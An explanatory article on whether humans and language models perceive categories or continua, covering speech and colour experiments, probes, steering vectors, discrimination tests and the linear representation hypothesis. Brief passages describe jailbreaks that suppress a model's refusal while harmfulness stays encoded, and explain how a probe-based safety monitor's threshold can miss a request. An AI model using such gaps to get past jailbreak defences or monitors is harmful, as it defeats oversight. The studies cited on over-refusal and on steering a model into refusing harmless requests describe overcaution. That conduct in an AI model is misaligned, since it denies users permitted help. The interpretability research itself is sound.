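# Do language models represent concepts as categories or along continuous scales?

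## Categorical perception and how language models hold concepts

Categorical perception is the tendency to tell two stimuli apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they are equally far apart within one category. For example, a blue and a green near the border between them look more different than two blues the same distance apart. Psychologists first described the effect in speech in the 1950s and have exact tests for it. Researchers now run versions of those tests on large language models.

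A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and many of the concepts it handles come in degrees, such as size, warmth, anger and danger. When one of these increases gradually in the text, the numbers inside the model may also change gradually, or they may hardly move and then jump. Someone who monitors these numbers for signs of danger needs to know whether a reading halfway up the scale means "somewhat dangerous" or whether readings mean very little below some threshold.

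### The speech experiment

A listener hears many acoustically different sounds as "b". Some of those sounds lie on a continuum, a series that changes in small steps, with "d" further along. Phonemes are the consonants and vowels that a language treats as distinct. In *The Discrimination of Speech Sounds Within and Across Phoneme Boundaries*, Alvin Liberman, Katherine Harris and colleagues (1957) asked whether, for the same acoustic difference, listeners can tell two sounds apart more easily when a phoneme boundary lies between them. They expected so, partly because of what people commonly experience when they learn a new language.

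The group worked with synthetic speech. Franklin Cooper had invented a machine at their laboratory, the Pattern Playback, that converted pictures of acoustic patterns back into sound, according to the laboratory history, Haskins Laboratories' *Legacy*. The 1957 series ran in evenly spaced syllables from "b" through "d" to "g". *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* reports that the probability of hearing "b" rather than "d" fell rapidly at one point in the series, and that listeners switched just as quickly from "d" to "g" further along. Listeners also heard the same acoustic difference more easily when it separated two categories than when it lay inside one.

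The main evidence for categorical perception is how easily people tell sounds apart. People who may answer only "b" or "d" have to switch somewhere, and a sharp switch could reflect the choice of answers as much as what they hear. Formal tests therefore compare how people label sounds with how well they tell them apart.

Researchers at first believed that categorical perception occurred only in speech, a view that Haskins Laboratories no longer holds. They still disagree about how much categories shape perception. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, calls the effect an artefact of task demands and concludes that people encode sound largely continuously. Some of the evidence comes from brain recordings in *Continuous perception and graded categorization* by Toscano, McMurray and colleagues (2010). Listeners categorised spoken words that varied in voice onset time, the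 short delay before the vocal folds start to vibrate, which separates "b" from "p". About 100 milliseconds after the sound, the brain's electrical response tracked voice onset time and showed no influence of the category. At about 450 milliseconds, a response that accompanies categorisation still reflected differences within a category.

So a listener who says only "b" or "p" can have graded information in the brain while choosing. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes an older compromise that allows for both a continuous auditory mode of perception and a categorical phonemic one. Either way, whether a person's perception looks categorical depends on where the researcher measures, and the same is true of language models.

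### Inside a language model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For example, "unlocking" might become "unlock" and "ing". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer, such as the one for "ing" after layer 12. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. A ten-token question therefore produces 40,960 numbers at each layer and about 1.3 million across all 32 layers.

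The layers share a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's update as

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})\big)$$

where $x^{l}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$. If layer 3 adds the information that "bank" in a certain sentence means a riverbank, layer 20 can still use it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Information in it persists until some layer actively deletes it.

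The attention block in the formula moves information between tokens. For example, in "I bought a lock and cannot open it", attention can carry information from "lock" to "it". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, works on each token separately and transforms the information already there. At "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, it might add information about basketball.

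The additions in the formula cannot by themselves turn a gradual change into an abrupt one, such as a jump between categories, because a sum changes only a little when each of its terms changes a little. Any abrupt change must arise inside the blocks, where attention computes its weights and the MLP applies a non-linear function, or in the rescaling of the vectors, which the formula omits for simplicity.

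After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the logit for "Paris" should be higher than the logit for "Rome". The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. The prediction comes from the last position in the text, the only one whose activation can draw on the entire input, so researchers often look there to study how a model represents a whole request.

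They have two main tools. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that they train to read a concept from activations. For an activation $h$, a linear probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that come from training on examples. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much when a request is emotional, gives an example. It uses probes at the last position of the input to find the direction that separates refusal from compliance, and then scores each activation by how far it leans toward refusal. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers. A probe can detect that information is present at some layer, but this does not explain how the model uses the information, or whether it does.

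A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to activations to make a concept more or less active:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, built a steering vector for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding such a vector can make a model refuse a harmless request, so experimenters can use a steering vector, unlike a probe, to test whether a direction affects behaviour. They can also raise $\alpha$ in equal steps and observe the effect, much as the speech researchers varied sounds with the Pattern Playback.

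### What "perceive" can mean for a model

The claim that a model perceives danger categorically has two meanings that an experiment can test. It need not imply that the model experiences anything.

Later layers may respond in nearly the same way to a whole range of earlier activations, then very differently once an activation passes some point. Researchers can test this by moving an activation slightly at one layer and measuring how far the activations move some layers later. Finlayson and colleagues did this and found regions that later layers compress, which they call basins, separated by zones that those layers stretch.

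Categorical perception can also mean that a model's descriptions of its own internal state change abruptly while the state changes smoothly. To test this, a researcher could ask the model how strongly the idea of danger is active in it at that moment. Asking "Is this request harmful?" would not test it, because that question is about the request. The researcher can check the model's description of its state only if she knows the true state, for example because she set it herself with a steering vector.

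A system can have the all-or-none response without being able to report it. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on at 19 degrees but can't report that it has done so. A model could also respond to danger by fine degrees and still answer "yes" or "no" when asked about its state, if only because it was asked a yes-or-no question.

### Four places where a category could appear

Suppose someone writes six requests about door locks. The first asks how a pin tumbler lock works. The third asks how people open one after losing the key, and the sixth asks how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed while she is away. Raters judge the six to be equally far apart in harmfulness. (This is shakier than the speech case, where the experimenters could space the sounds by physical measurement. Harmfulness has no unit, so the even spacing is only as good as the raters.)

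A category could appear in how the model encodes the input, in how later layers transform that encoding, in the model's answer, or in how an outside monitor reads the model.

The encoding is the activation at the end of each request in some middle layer. If harmfulness is a direction in activation space along which intensity varies smoothly, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, the six activations should lie at roughly even distances along that direction. They might instead form two clumps with a wide gap between them. Such a gap could come from the wording alone, without any knowledge of what counts as harmful, because a word like "neighbour" is either in the request or it isn't. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found a similar widening where written numbers gain a digit, including in Llama, Mistral and Phi models that could not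 report the category distinction.

The answer also depends on which quantity the researcher measures. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction came from the request itself, and the refusal direction came from the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. With the lock requests, harmfulness could therefore rise evenly while the tendency to refuse jumps, and two researchers could disagree about whether the encoding is categorical or continuous because they measured different quantities.

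Later layers may add a category that the encoding lacks. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found that activations from refusals fall in one basin and activations from compliant answers fall in another. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. If the lock requests move in even steps across the border between two such basins, the first few steps should have little effect downstream, and the step that crosses the border should have a large one.

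The model's answer adds another complication, which the invented numbers below illustrate. They assume that the encoding is perfectly gradual, with a harmfulness score that rises from 1 to 6, and that the model's first token begins either a refusal or a helpful reply. The logit gap is the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying. The monitor is a probe that reads the harmfulness score and flags anything above 4.5.

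| Request (and its score) | Logit gap, gradual later layers | Chance of refusal | Logit gap, abrupt later layers | Chance of refusal | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 1% | −5 | 1% | no flag |
| 2 | −3 | 5% | −5 | 1% | no flag |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | −5 | 1% | no flag |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 5 | 99% | no flag |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 5 | 99% | flag |
| 6 | 5 | 99% | 5 | 99% | flag |

With gradual later layers, the logit gap grows by the same amount at every step, so nothing inside this model is categorical. The chance of refusal still follows an S-shaped curve, rising by 46 percentage points between requests 3 and 4, because the softmax converts the logit gap into a probability nonlinearly. If the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, the curve becomes a single jump, and the model complies with the first three requests and refuses the other three. A model with abrupt later layers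 gives the same six answers.

Sampling many answers to each request would separate these two models, since the gradual one refuses request 3 27 times in 100 and the abrupt one about once in 100. But sampling can't always tell a gradual model from an abrupt one. If the gradual model's logit gap were five times as steep, it would run from −25 to 25, passing through −5 at request 3 and 5 at request 4, and the refusal rates would be almost the same as the abrupt model's. A sharp switch in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a category internally.

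The monitor's reading depends on both the monitor and the model. Here the flag is all-or-none only because someone chose a threshold, and that threshold sits in a different place from the model's own switch, so request 4 gets a refusal but no flag. A probe that outputs a probability can also mislead, because it usually passes its score through an S-shaped function, which produces a bend even where the activations have none. Conversely, a graded raw score doesn't show that the concept is graded, because a linear probe like the one in *EmoRSS* can output any number on a scale whether the activations spread evenly along it or cluster at two points. In the invented model with abrupt later layers, the raw harmfulness score rises by one unit between requests 3 and 4, as it does at every other step, while the chance of refusal goes from 1% to 99%.

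## Testing for categories with identification and discrimination curves

Formal tests of categorical perception combine two tasks. In the identification task, people label each step of a continuum, and in the discrimination task, they try to tell nearby steps apart.

### The identification curve

Voice onset time makes a convenient continuum. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks*, put an English "b" at around 0 milliseconds and a "p" at around 40 or more, with the boundary near 20. An experimenter might build nine syllables from 0 to 40 milliseconds in steps of 5, play each one many times in random order, and ask the listener to press "b" or "p". The share of "p" answers at each step, plotted along the continuum, is the identification curve. Researchers usually fit a logistic function to it:

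$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

Here $x$ is the voice onset time, $x_0$ is the boundary at which both answers are equally likely, and $k$ sets the slope. With a boundary at 20 milliseconds and $k = 0.3$ per millisecond, the listener answers "p" 5% of the time at 10 milliseconds and 95% of the time at 30. With $k = 0.1$, those figures are 27% and 73%.

Apfelbaum's group shows that the slope of an identification curve does not reveal whether a listener hears categories. A listener who hears every nuance can produce a steep slope by always picking the likelier answer, like the gradual model that always outputs its top token. A shallow slope could come from a listener who hears a sound as 60% "b" and presses "b" on 60% of trials, or from a strictly categorical listener with noisy hearing, who sometimes hears 15 milliseconds as 25.

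The slope can even mislead about which listeners hear more categorically. When McMurray and colleagues tracked children's eye movements in 2018, younger children were less sensitive than older ones to differences within a category. Noise made their slopes shallower, which looks like less categorical hearing. The position of the boundary is a more reliable measure, and Apfelbaum and colleagues do not object to using forced choices to measure how it moves, for example when a listener adapts to an accent.

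### Discrimination and d-prime

In the ABX task, a listener hears two different sounds, A and B, then a third, X, that is identical to one of them, and says which one it matches. A listener who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. In the same-different (AX) task, the listener hears two sounds and says whether they differ.

The experimenter keeps the distance within each pair fixed and moves the pair along the continuum. The discrimination curve plots accuracy for each pair against its position. *Moving away from deficiency models* gives a typical example: listeners tell 10 from 30 milliseconds quite well, because the pair straddles the boundary, and 40 from 60 poorly, because both are heard as "p". The 1957 experiment used pairs of sounds that were one, two or three steps apart. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) reports that accuracy rose with the distance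 and that the advantage at the boundaries appeared at all three distances.

Raw accuracy has a weakness in the same-different task, because it mixes what a listener can hear with how willing she is to say "different". The sensitivity measure d-prime separates the two. It assumes that the same sound makes a slightly different impression each time, so that the impressions from two sounds form overlapping bell curves. D-prime is the distance between the centres of those curves in standard deviations:

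$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of truly different pairs that she calls different, $F$ is the share of identical pairs that she calls different, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean. A listener with $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.16$ has a d-prime of about 2. So does a more cautious one with $H = 0.50$ and $F = 0.02$, although her raw accuracy is 74% against the other's 84%. (Strictly, this formula fits a task with one sound per trial. A same-different task compares two noisy impressions and needs a correction.)

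### What labels alone predict

Suppose a listener keeps nothing of a sound except its label. In an ABX trial she silently labels all three sounds. If A and B have different labels, she picks the one whose label matches X. If they have the same label, she guesses. Her expected accuracy is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that she labels each of the two sounds "b". Both numbers come straight from her identification curve.

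For a pair across the boundary, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20, the difference is 0.70. Half the square of that is 0.245, and adding it to the 0.5 expected from guessing gives a prediction of about 75% correct. Counting trials gives the same answer. A and B get different labels on 74% of trials, and she answers correctly by matching labels on 61.5% of all trials, since she sometimes mislabels X. She guesses on the remaining 26% and gets half of those right, which adds 13 percentage points. For a pair inside the category, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90, the prediction is 50.3%, which is practically chance.

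In the strongest version of categorical perception, as Goldstone and Hendrickson describe it, the way people label sounds completely predicts how well they tell them apart. If observed accuracy matches this prediction along the whole continuum, the listener behaves as if she had only labels. This rarely happens. People usually do better than predicted, so they must be using something besides the label. Vowels are the clearest case, since listeners can tell apart vowels that they label identically.

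It also matters where discrimination exceeds the labelling prediction. A similar excess at every step suggests that the listener has ordinary continuous information alongside the labels. If the excess is concentrated at the boundary, perception may be stretched there by more than labelling explains. Cacioli attributes to McMurray a strict test in which discrimination must exceed the labelling prediction, but McMurray defines categorical perception as a relationship between identification and discrimination. He disputes the claim that listeners perceive speech "solely in terms of linguistic categories", and excess accuracy is evidence against that claim.

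A discrimination peak at the boundary also doesn't prove that the category caused it. Four-month-old infants are already more sensitive to acoustic differences in the same regions where adults are, so phonetic boundaries may have developed where hearing was already sharp. Goldstone and Hendrickson also point out that Massaro and Cohen's model of perception predicts better discrimination at boundaries even though the information it takes in is completely continuous.

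### The case against the human evidence

McMurray argues that fifty years of work have refuted the strongest forms of categorical perception in speech and produced "little strong evidence for any form of it".

Much of his case rests on the ABX task, in which the listener has to remember A and B until X arrives. The memory of a sound fades quickly, while the memory of a label lasts, so a listener who heard the difference may have only the labels left when she has to answer. As this account predicts, longer gaps between the sounds make the results more categorical. *Grouping in object recognition* describes a task that places almost no load on memory. The listener hears one sound per trial and says whether it was A or B, with the same two sounds throughout a block. She can then detect far smaller differences in voice onset time, and the smallest difference she can detect is unrelated to where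 her language puts the boundary.

Schouten, Gerrits and van Hessen, in *The end of categorical perception as we know it*, emphasize response bias in the discrimination task rather than memory. In ABX, for instance, people tend to answer that X matches B. Schouten's group tested the same sounds in several tasks, and in one of them discrimination was strong and unrelated to the category boundary. Whether memory or bias has the larger effect, the boundary peak depends on the task, which makes it hard to treat the peak as a fact about hearing.

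Response times can also reveal graded information. Pisoni and Tash found in 1974 that people take longer to answer "same" to two slightly different "b"s than to two identical ones, so they must have registered the difference. Other methods don't ask for a comparison. Hearing "king" speeds up the recognition of "queen", but less so when the "k" is closer to "g". *Maintaining information about speech input during accent adaptation* describes an experiment in which McMurray and colleagues showed people a screen with objects such as a telephone and something representing "Delaware", and varied the voice onset time of the "t" in "telephone". Some listeners looked at the wrong object first. The more ambiguous the "t", the longer they took to look back at the right one after the rest of the word had made it clear.

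Averages like these could hide a categorical listener who mishears some trials. Eye-tracking researchers therefore analyse only the trials on which the person finally chose the right word, and the graded pattern remains. In brain recordings cited by Apfelbaum and colleagues, Sarrett and others also found that continuous acoustic detail was still present up to 900 milliseconds after the sound.

### Colour words and learned categories

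The evidence on the other side comes mostly from outside speech. Russian has no single word for blue. Speakers must choose between "goluboy" for lighter blues and "siniy" for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares at once and asked which of the bottom two matched the top one. All three stayed on the screen, so memory mattered little. For similar shades, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds when the two candidates fell on opposite sides of their boundary and 1,288 when they fell on the same side. English speakers had no such advantage. (Goldstone and Hendrickson's review wrongly credits both groups with it.)

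When the Russian speakers had to silently rehearse a string of digits, their advantage disappeared. Remembering a spatial pattern, which is about as hard, left it intact. The words therefore seem to affect the decision while a person is making it, and there is little sign that they permanently change how she sees blue. For the same similar shades, however, Russian speakers were right 87% of the time across the boundary and 93% within a category, the opposite of what categorical perception predicts. Winawer and colleagues checked for a trade-off between speed and accuracy and concluded that it could not explain the result.

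Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, later tried to repeat the finding using the same tasks with more trials per pair of colours. They found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues, though they did find one between light blue and green. The replication was not exact, because their monitor could not reproduce five of the original twenty shades and most of their Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states. Martinovic and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for the original result, which is that dark shades are harder to tell apart on a light background, so dark pairs would have raised the average response time within categories.

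Martinovic and colleagues also review experiments that calibrated colour differences more carefully. Witzel and Gegenfurtner found that people do not detect smaller differences at colour boundaries than elsewhere, though they respond faster there to differences they can easily see. Cropper and colleagues found no effect of categories on d-prime. Colour words do affect memory. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes experiments in which English speakers and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, each picked out a briefly shown colour more reliably when the alternative belonged to a different colour category in their own language. The colour results give much stronger support for an effect of categories on speed and memory than for an effect on what people can see.

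Learned categories make a stronger case, because the experimenter decides who learns what. Goldstone (1994) trained people to sort sixteen squares, which came in four sizes and four brightnesses. Some learned to sort by brightness and others by size. Those who sorted by brightness became better at noticing differences in brightness, especially between the two middle values, where the category boundary lay. Uneven spacing of the squares can't explain this, since everyone saw the same squares. The details vary between laboratories, though. Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, found that members of a category came to look more alike, but found no effect when the stimuli varied along only one dimension. De Leeuw (2016) tested whether the difficulty of the stimuli or the choice of test could explain such discrepancies, and found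 that neither did.

### Running the tests on a language model

An experimenter can build a continuum for a model out of text or activations. For text, the experimenter usually changes one word or number in a carrier sentence. Cacioli put numbers into eight sentences such as "Approximately N cases were observed", using four for identification and the other four for measuring activations. Even with numbers, the experimenter has to choose a scale, because smooth encoding can look uneven on the wrong one. The steps from 4 to 5 and from 19 to 20 are the same size as differences, but the first is a 25% increase and the second is about 5%.

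For activations, the experimenter takes the vectors $h_A$ and $h_B$ from two endpoint texts and mixes them:

$$h_t = (1 - t)\,h_A + t\,h_B$$

A researcher can increase $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps as small as she likes, which she can't do with text. But text may never produce the vectors in the middle, and they can also be too short. The midpoint of two equally long vectors at right angles is about 30% shorter than either, so a sudden change there might reflect the unusual length rather than the concept.

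D-prime is hard to apply to a network because it measures a difference against the noise in a listener's impressions, and a network has no such noise. The same text gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If two activations differ at all, an ideal observer could tell them apart on every trial, so d-prime would be infinite for every pair on the continuum. Sampling the model's answers adds variation only at the output, where it reflects the softmax. An experimenter can also treat different carrier sentences as repeated trials and divide the distance between two steps by the spread across sentences. This gives a usable number, but it measures how consistent a distinction is across wordings, not how finely the model resolves it.

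Behavioural tests also run into ceiling accuracy. An ABX question in plain text would probably be trivial, because attention can find the option that repeats X exactly. Judging which of two numbers is larger isn't much harder. In Cacioli's experiment, four models got at least 99.9% of such questions right, so a rule fixed in advance excluded every test that needed d-prime.

The logit gap between the two answers still varies when accuracy no longer does. A gap of 7 gives the right answer 99.9% of the time and a gap of 12 gives it 99.9994% of the time, so accuracy barely distinguishes two pairs with those gaps. Cacioli uses the size of the gap as a stand-in for human reaction time. The substitute is reasonable but loose, since the gap measures how strongly the model favours an answer, and the model uses the same amount of computation on easy and hard pairs.

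Models also tend to favour an answer for its position, such as whichever option comes first. The standard remedy is to ask every question in both orders and average the results, but averaging probabilities can hide a preference that averaging logit gaps would recover. Suppose a model favours "large" by 4 logits, which alone would give it a probability of 98%, and favours the first option by 8. If the two effects add, the gap in favour of "large" is 12 when it comes first and −4 when it comes second. Averaging the gaps recovers the 4. Averaging the probabilities, which are almost 100% and about 2%, gives 51%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference. Cacioli averaged probabilities, so the flat identification curves of the models with the strongest position bias may understate the distinctions those models make.

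Researchers can also measure distances between a model's activations, which doesn't require the model to give an answer. This measure corresponds to the most popular explanation of categorical perception in humans, that categories warp perceptual space. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares networks that model Russian and English speakers. The average dissimilarity between shades of blue was 11.93 in the Russian networks and 7.92 in the English ones, while for shades of green it was nearly the same, at 7.08 and 7.05. The result for green makes this persuasive, because a network that spread all colours further apart would have separated the greens too. Researchers can use Fisher information to measure how sensitively a code responds to very small changes in the stimulus.

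### Representational similarity analysis

With more than a few items, there are many distances to interpret at once, so representational similarity analysis compares the whole table of measured distances with the table a theory predicts.

This hypothetical example has four texts at equal steps along a continuum, with a category boundary between steps 2 and 3. A continuous theory predicts that the distance between two texts grows with the number of steps between them. A purely categorical theory predicts no distance within a category and the same distance between any two texts on opposite sides of the boundary, as with a listener who keeps only labels. A mixed theory adds a constant to the continuous distance when two texts are on opposite sides of the boundary. The measured distances in the last column are invented.

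| Pair | Continuous | Categorical | Mixed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.41 |

The researcher ranks the six measured distances from smallest to largest, ranks the distances each theory predicts in the same way, and correlates the measured ranks with the predicted ones. The correlation is 0.93 for the continuous theory, 0.83 for the categorical one and 0.97 for the mixed one. All three theories fit well, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence for any one of them. The mixed theory fits better than the continuous one only because steps 2 and 3 are further apart than the other two neighbouring pairs.

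Ranks also discard the size of the differences between distances. The correlations would be the same whether the distance between steps 2 and 3 were 0.12, a negligible widening, or 0.29, a large one. A regression on the distances themselves estimates the size. Here the measured distance is roughly 0.10 per step plus 0.11 for crossing the boundary, so crossing the boundary adds about as much distance as one extra step. This added distance is called boundary expansion, the nearest thing in activation space to a discrimination peak.

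To check that a fit is not luck, researchers shuffle the items many times and see how often a random order fits as well. Four items are too few because they have only 24 orders, and each order predicts the same table as its mirror image, so a random order would match even a perfect fit one time in twelve. Cacioli used seventeen numbers and 10,000 shuffles at each layer. A good result shows that the distances follow the theory better than chance, but showing that a theory with a boundary fits better than one without requires a direct comparison of the two and a control position where no boundary exists.

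### What a convincing demonstration needs

- A continuum with evenly spaced steps, on a scale that the researcher chose before looking at the activations.
- A boundary fixed in advance, from the model's own identification curve or from people's labels. Picking the widest gap afterwards guarantees a positive result.
- Greater distances or logit gaps across the boundary than between equally spaced pairs on both sides of it, with the size of the difference as well as its rank.
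- A control with the same changes in wording, length and tokens but no change of category. Better still, two models that learned different categories, tested on the same stimuli.
- Several carrier sentences and both answer orders, with the logits averaged before anyone converts them to probabilities.
- A named layer and measure for every result, and an intervention on the activations if the claim is that the model uses the category.

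## What the linear representation hypothesis predicts along a continuum

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for at least four different claims. Only one of them predicts evenly spaced activations for evenly spaced stimuli, so the hypothesis is not necessarily the opposite of a categorical code.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

In 1976, Pitz and colleagues used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that people encode numbers along an imaginary line, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The modern hypothesis began with analogies between words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that a language model's vectors for "king" and "queen" differed in roughly the same way as its vectors for "man" and "woman", so adding the man-to-woman difference to "king" gives a vector close to "queen".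 Success on such analogies depended heavily on the test. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave the hypothesis its current wording, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

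Smith pointed out in 2024 that this wording could refer to all features or only to some. It is false of all features, since some language models represent the days of the week as a circle. But a claim about only some features is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features they meant. Lee's group therefore wants researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and set of texts that each claim covers, and how much error they allow.

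### Four claims and two models

Suppose raters read six complaint emails to a landlord about a broken boiler and judge that the anger rises evenly from the first to the sixth. Two imaginary models each encode anger along a single direction. In the even model, the emails sit at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 along that direction. In the clumped model, they sit at 1, 1.1, 1.2, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.

A linear probe can detect the emails' anger in both models. With a threshold at 3.5, it perfectly separates the three milder emails from the three angrier ones, and its margin is wider in the clumped model.

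Adding a vector can also make both models' output angrier. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start by defining a concept's vector by this kind of effect. Adding any positive multiple of the vector must raise the probability of the concept and leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged. The definition doesn't specify how large the increase must be, and they note that it contains "no notion of magnitude".

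A third claim is that concepts add up. The activation for an angry email in French would then be

$$h = b + x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the directions for anger and French, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are how active each one is. This could hold in both models, and it could hold even if $x_1$ only ever took two values.

The two models differ in whether length along a direction encodes intensity. Chris Olah calls this encoding "Intensity as Scaling" in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and distinguishes it from "Composition as Addition". If a more intense feature has a longer vector pointing the same way, then anger that rises evenly gives evenly spaced activations, as in the even model. Testing this prediction requires the raters, because without an independent measure of anger, someone could defend scaling in the clumped model by claiming that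 it represents the third email as mild and the fourth as furious.

Olah considered also requiring linear readability, but wasn't sure it belonged in the definition. When a model packs many concepts into one space, their directions overlap slightly, so a probe for one concept picks up traces of others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a lower bound showing that linear readability is a meaningfully stronger hypothesis than linear representation alone.

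Even a probe and a steering vector for the same concept are different kinds of object. Suppose someone doubles the first number in every activation and adjusts the rest of the model so that its outputs stay the same. For both to work as before, the first entry of the steering vector must double and the first entry of the probe must halve. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses differences like this to argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one doesn't necessarily support another.

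A good probe score can hide the difference between even and clumped codes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict each email's number from 1 to 6. In the even model it can be exactly right. In a model with only two positions, one for the first three emails and one for the last three, the best it can do is to predict 2 for the first group and 5 for the second. That still explains 77% of the variance, with a mean squared error of 0.67. A researcher who tolerates an error of 1 would call anger linear in both models. (With only six emails and thousands of numbers per activation, a probe could fit any six values exactly. A real test needs many more texts and has to score the probe on new ones.)

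Researchers can also mistake a linear representation for a non-linear one if they probe for the wrong feature. Lee's survey describes a model that Nanda and colleagues trained on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear probes could tell black from white only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence that the model represented the board non-linearly. But linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Probing for a continuous quantity on the wrong scale can mislead a researcher in the same way.

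### A sharp curve from evenly spaced activations

Suppose a model reads sentences about bathwater at seven evenly spaced temperatures, numbered $s = 0$ to $s = 6$, and then calls the water "cold" or "warm". Its code for temperature is perfectly linear:

$$h(s) = s\,v$$

Neighbouring activations are always the same distance apart, because $(s+1)v - sv = v$. A linear readout with weights $w$ turns the activation into a logit gap in favour of "warm":

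$$w \cdot h(s) - k s_0 = k(s - s_0), \qquad k = w \cdot v$$

Here $s_0$ is the boundary. The softmax then gives the probability of "warm":

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(s - s_0)}}$$

This is the same logistic function that researchers fit to people's identification curves. With the boundary at 3 and $v$ of length 1, three readouts give very different curves:

| Step | Distance to the next step | "Warm", $k = 0.5$ | "Warm", $k = 2$ | "Warm", $k = 8$ |
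|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 62% | 88% | 99.97% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 | – | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

The probability rises from 10% to 90% over $4.4/k$ steps, which is almost nine steps for the first readout and about half a step for the last. The activations are identical in all three cases, and multiplying $w$ by four turns the second curve into the third. A sharp identification curve alone therefore does not refute a continuous code. A shallow curve does not establish one either, because a model with just two activations, one per category, would answer "warm" 45% and 55% of the time if its logit gaps were −0.2 and 0.2.

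Discrimination that relies on the model's labels has the same problem. For the readout with $k = 2$, the labelling formula for ABX trials predicts 79% correct for steps 2 and 4, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and 51% for steps 0 and 2, even though both pairs are exactly two units apart in activation space.

Logits are more informative than probabilities. If the code and the readout are both linear, the gap between the two answers' logits follows a straight line, however steep the probability curve looks. If the gap bends or jumps, something between the stimulus and the answer isn't linear, but it could be the later layers or the researcher's scale rather than the code. The last layer leaves less doubt, because the logit gap there is the activation's position along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, apart from a constant and the usual rescaling. If the gaps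 are unevenly spaced, so are the activations along that direction.

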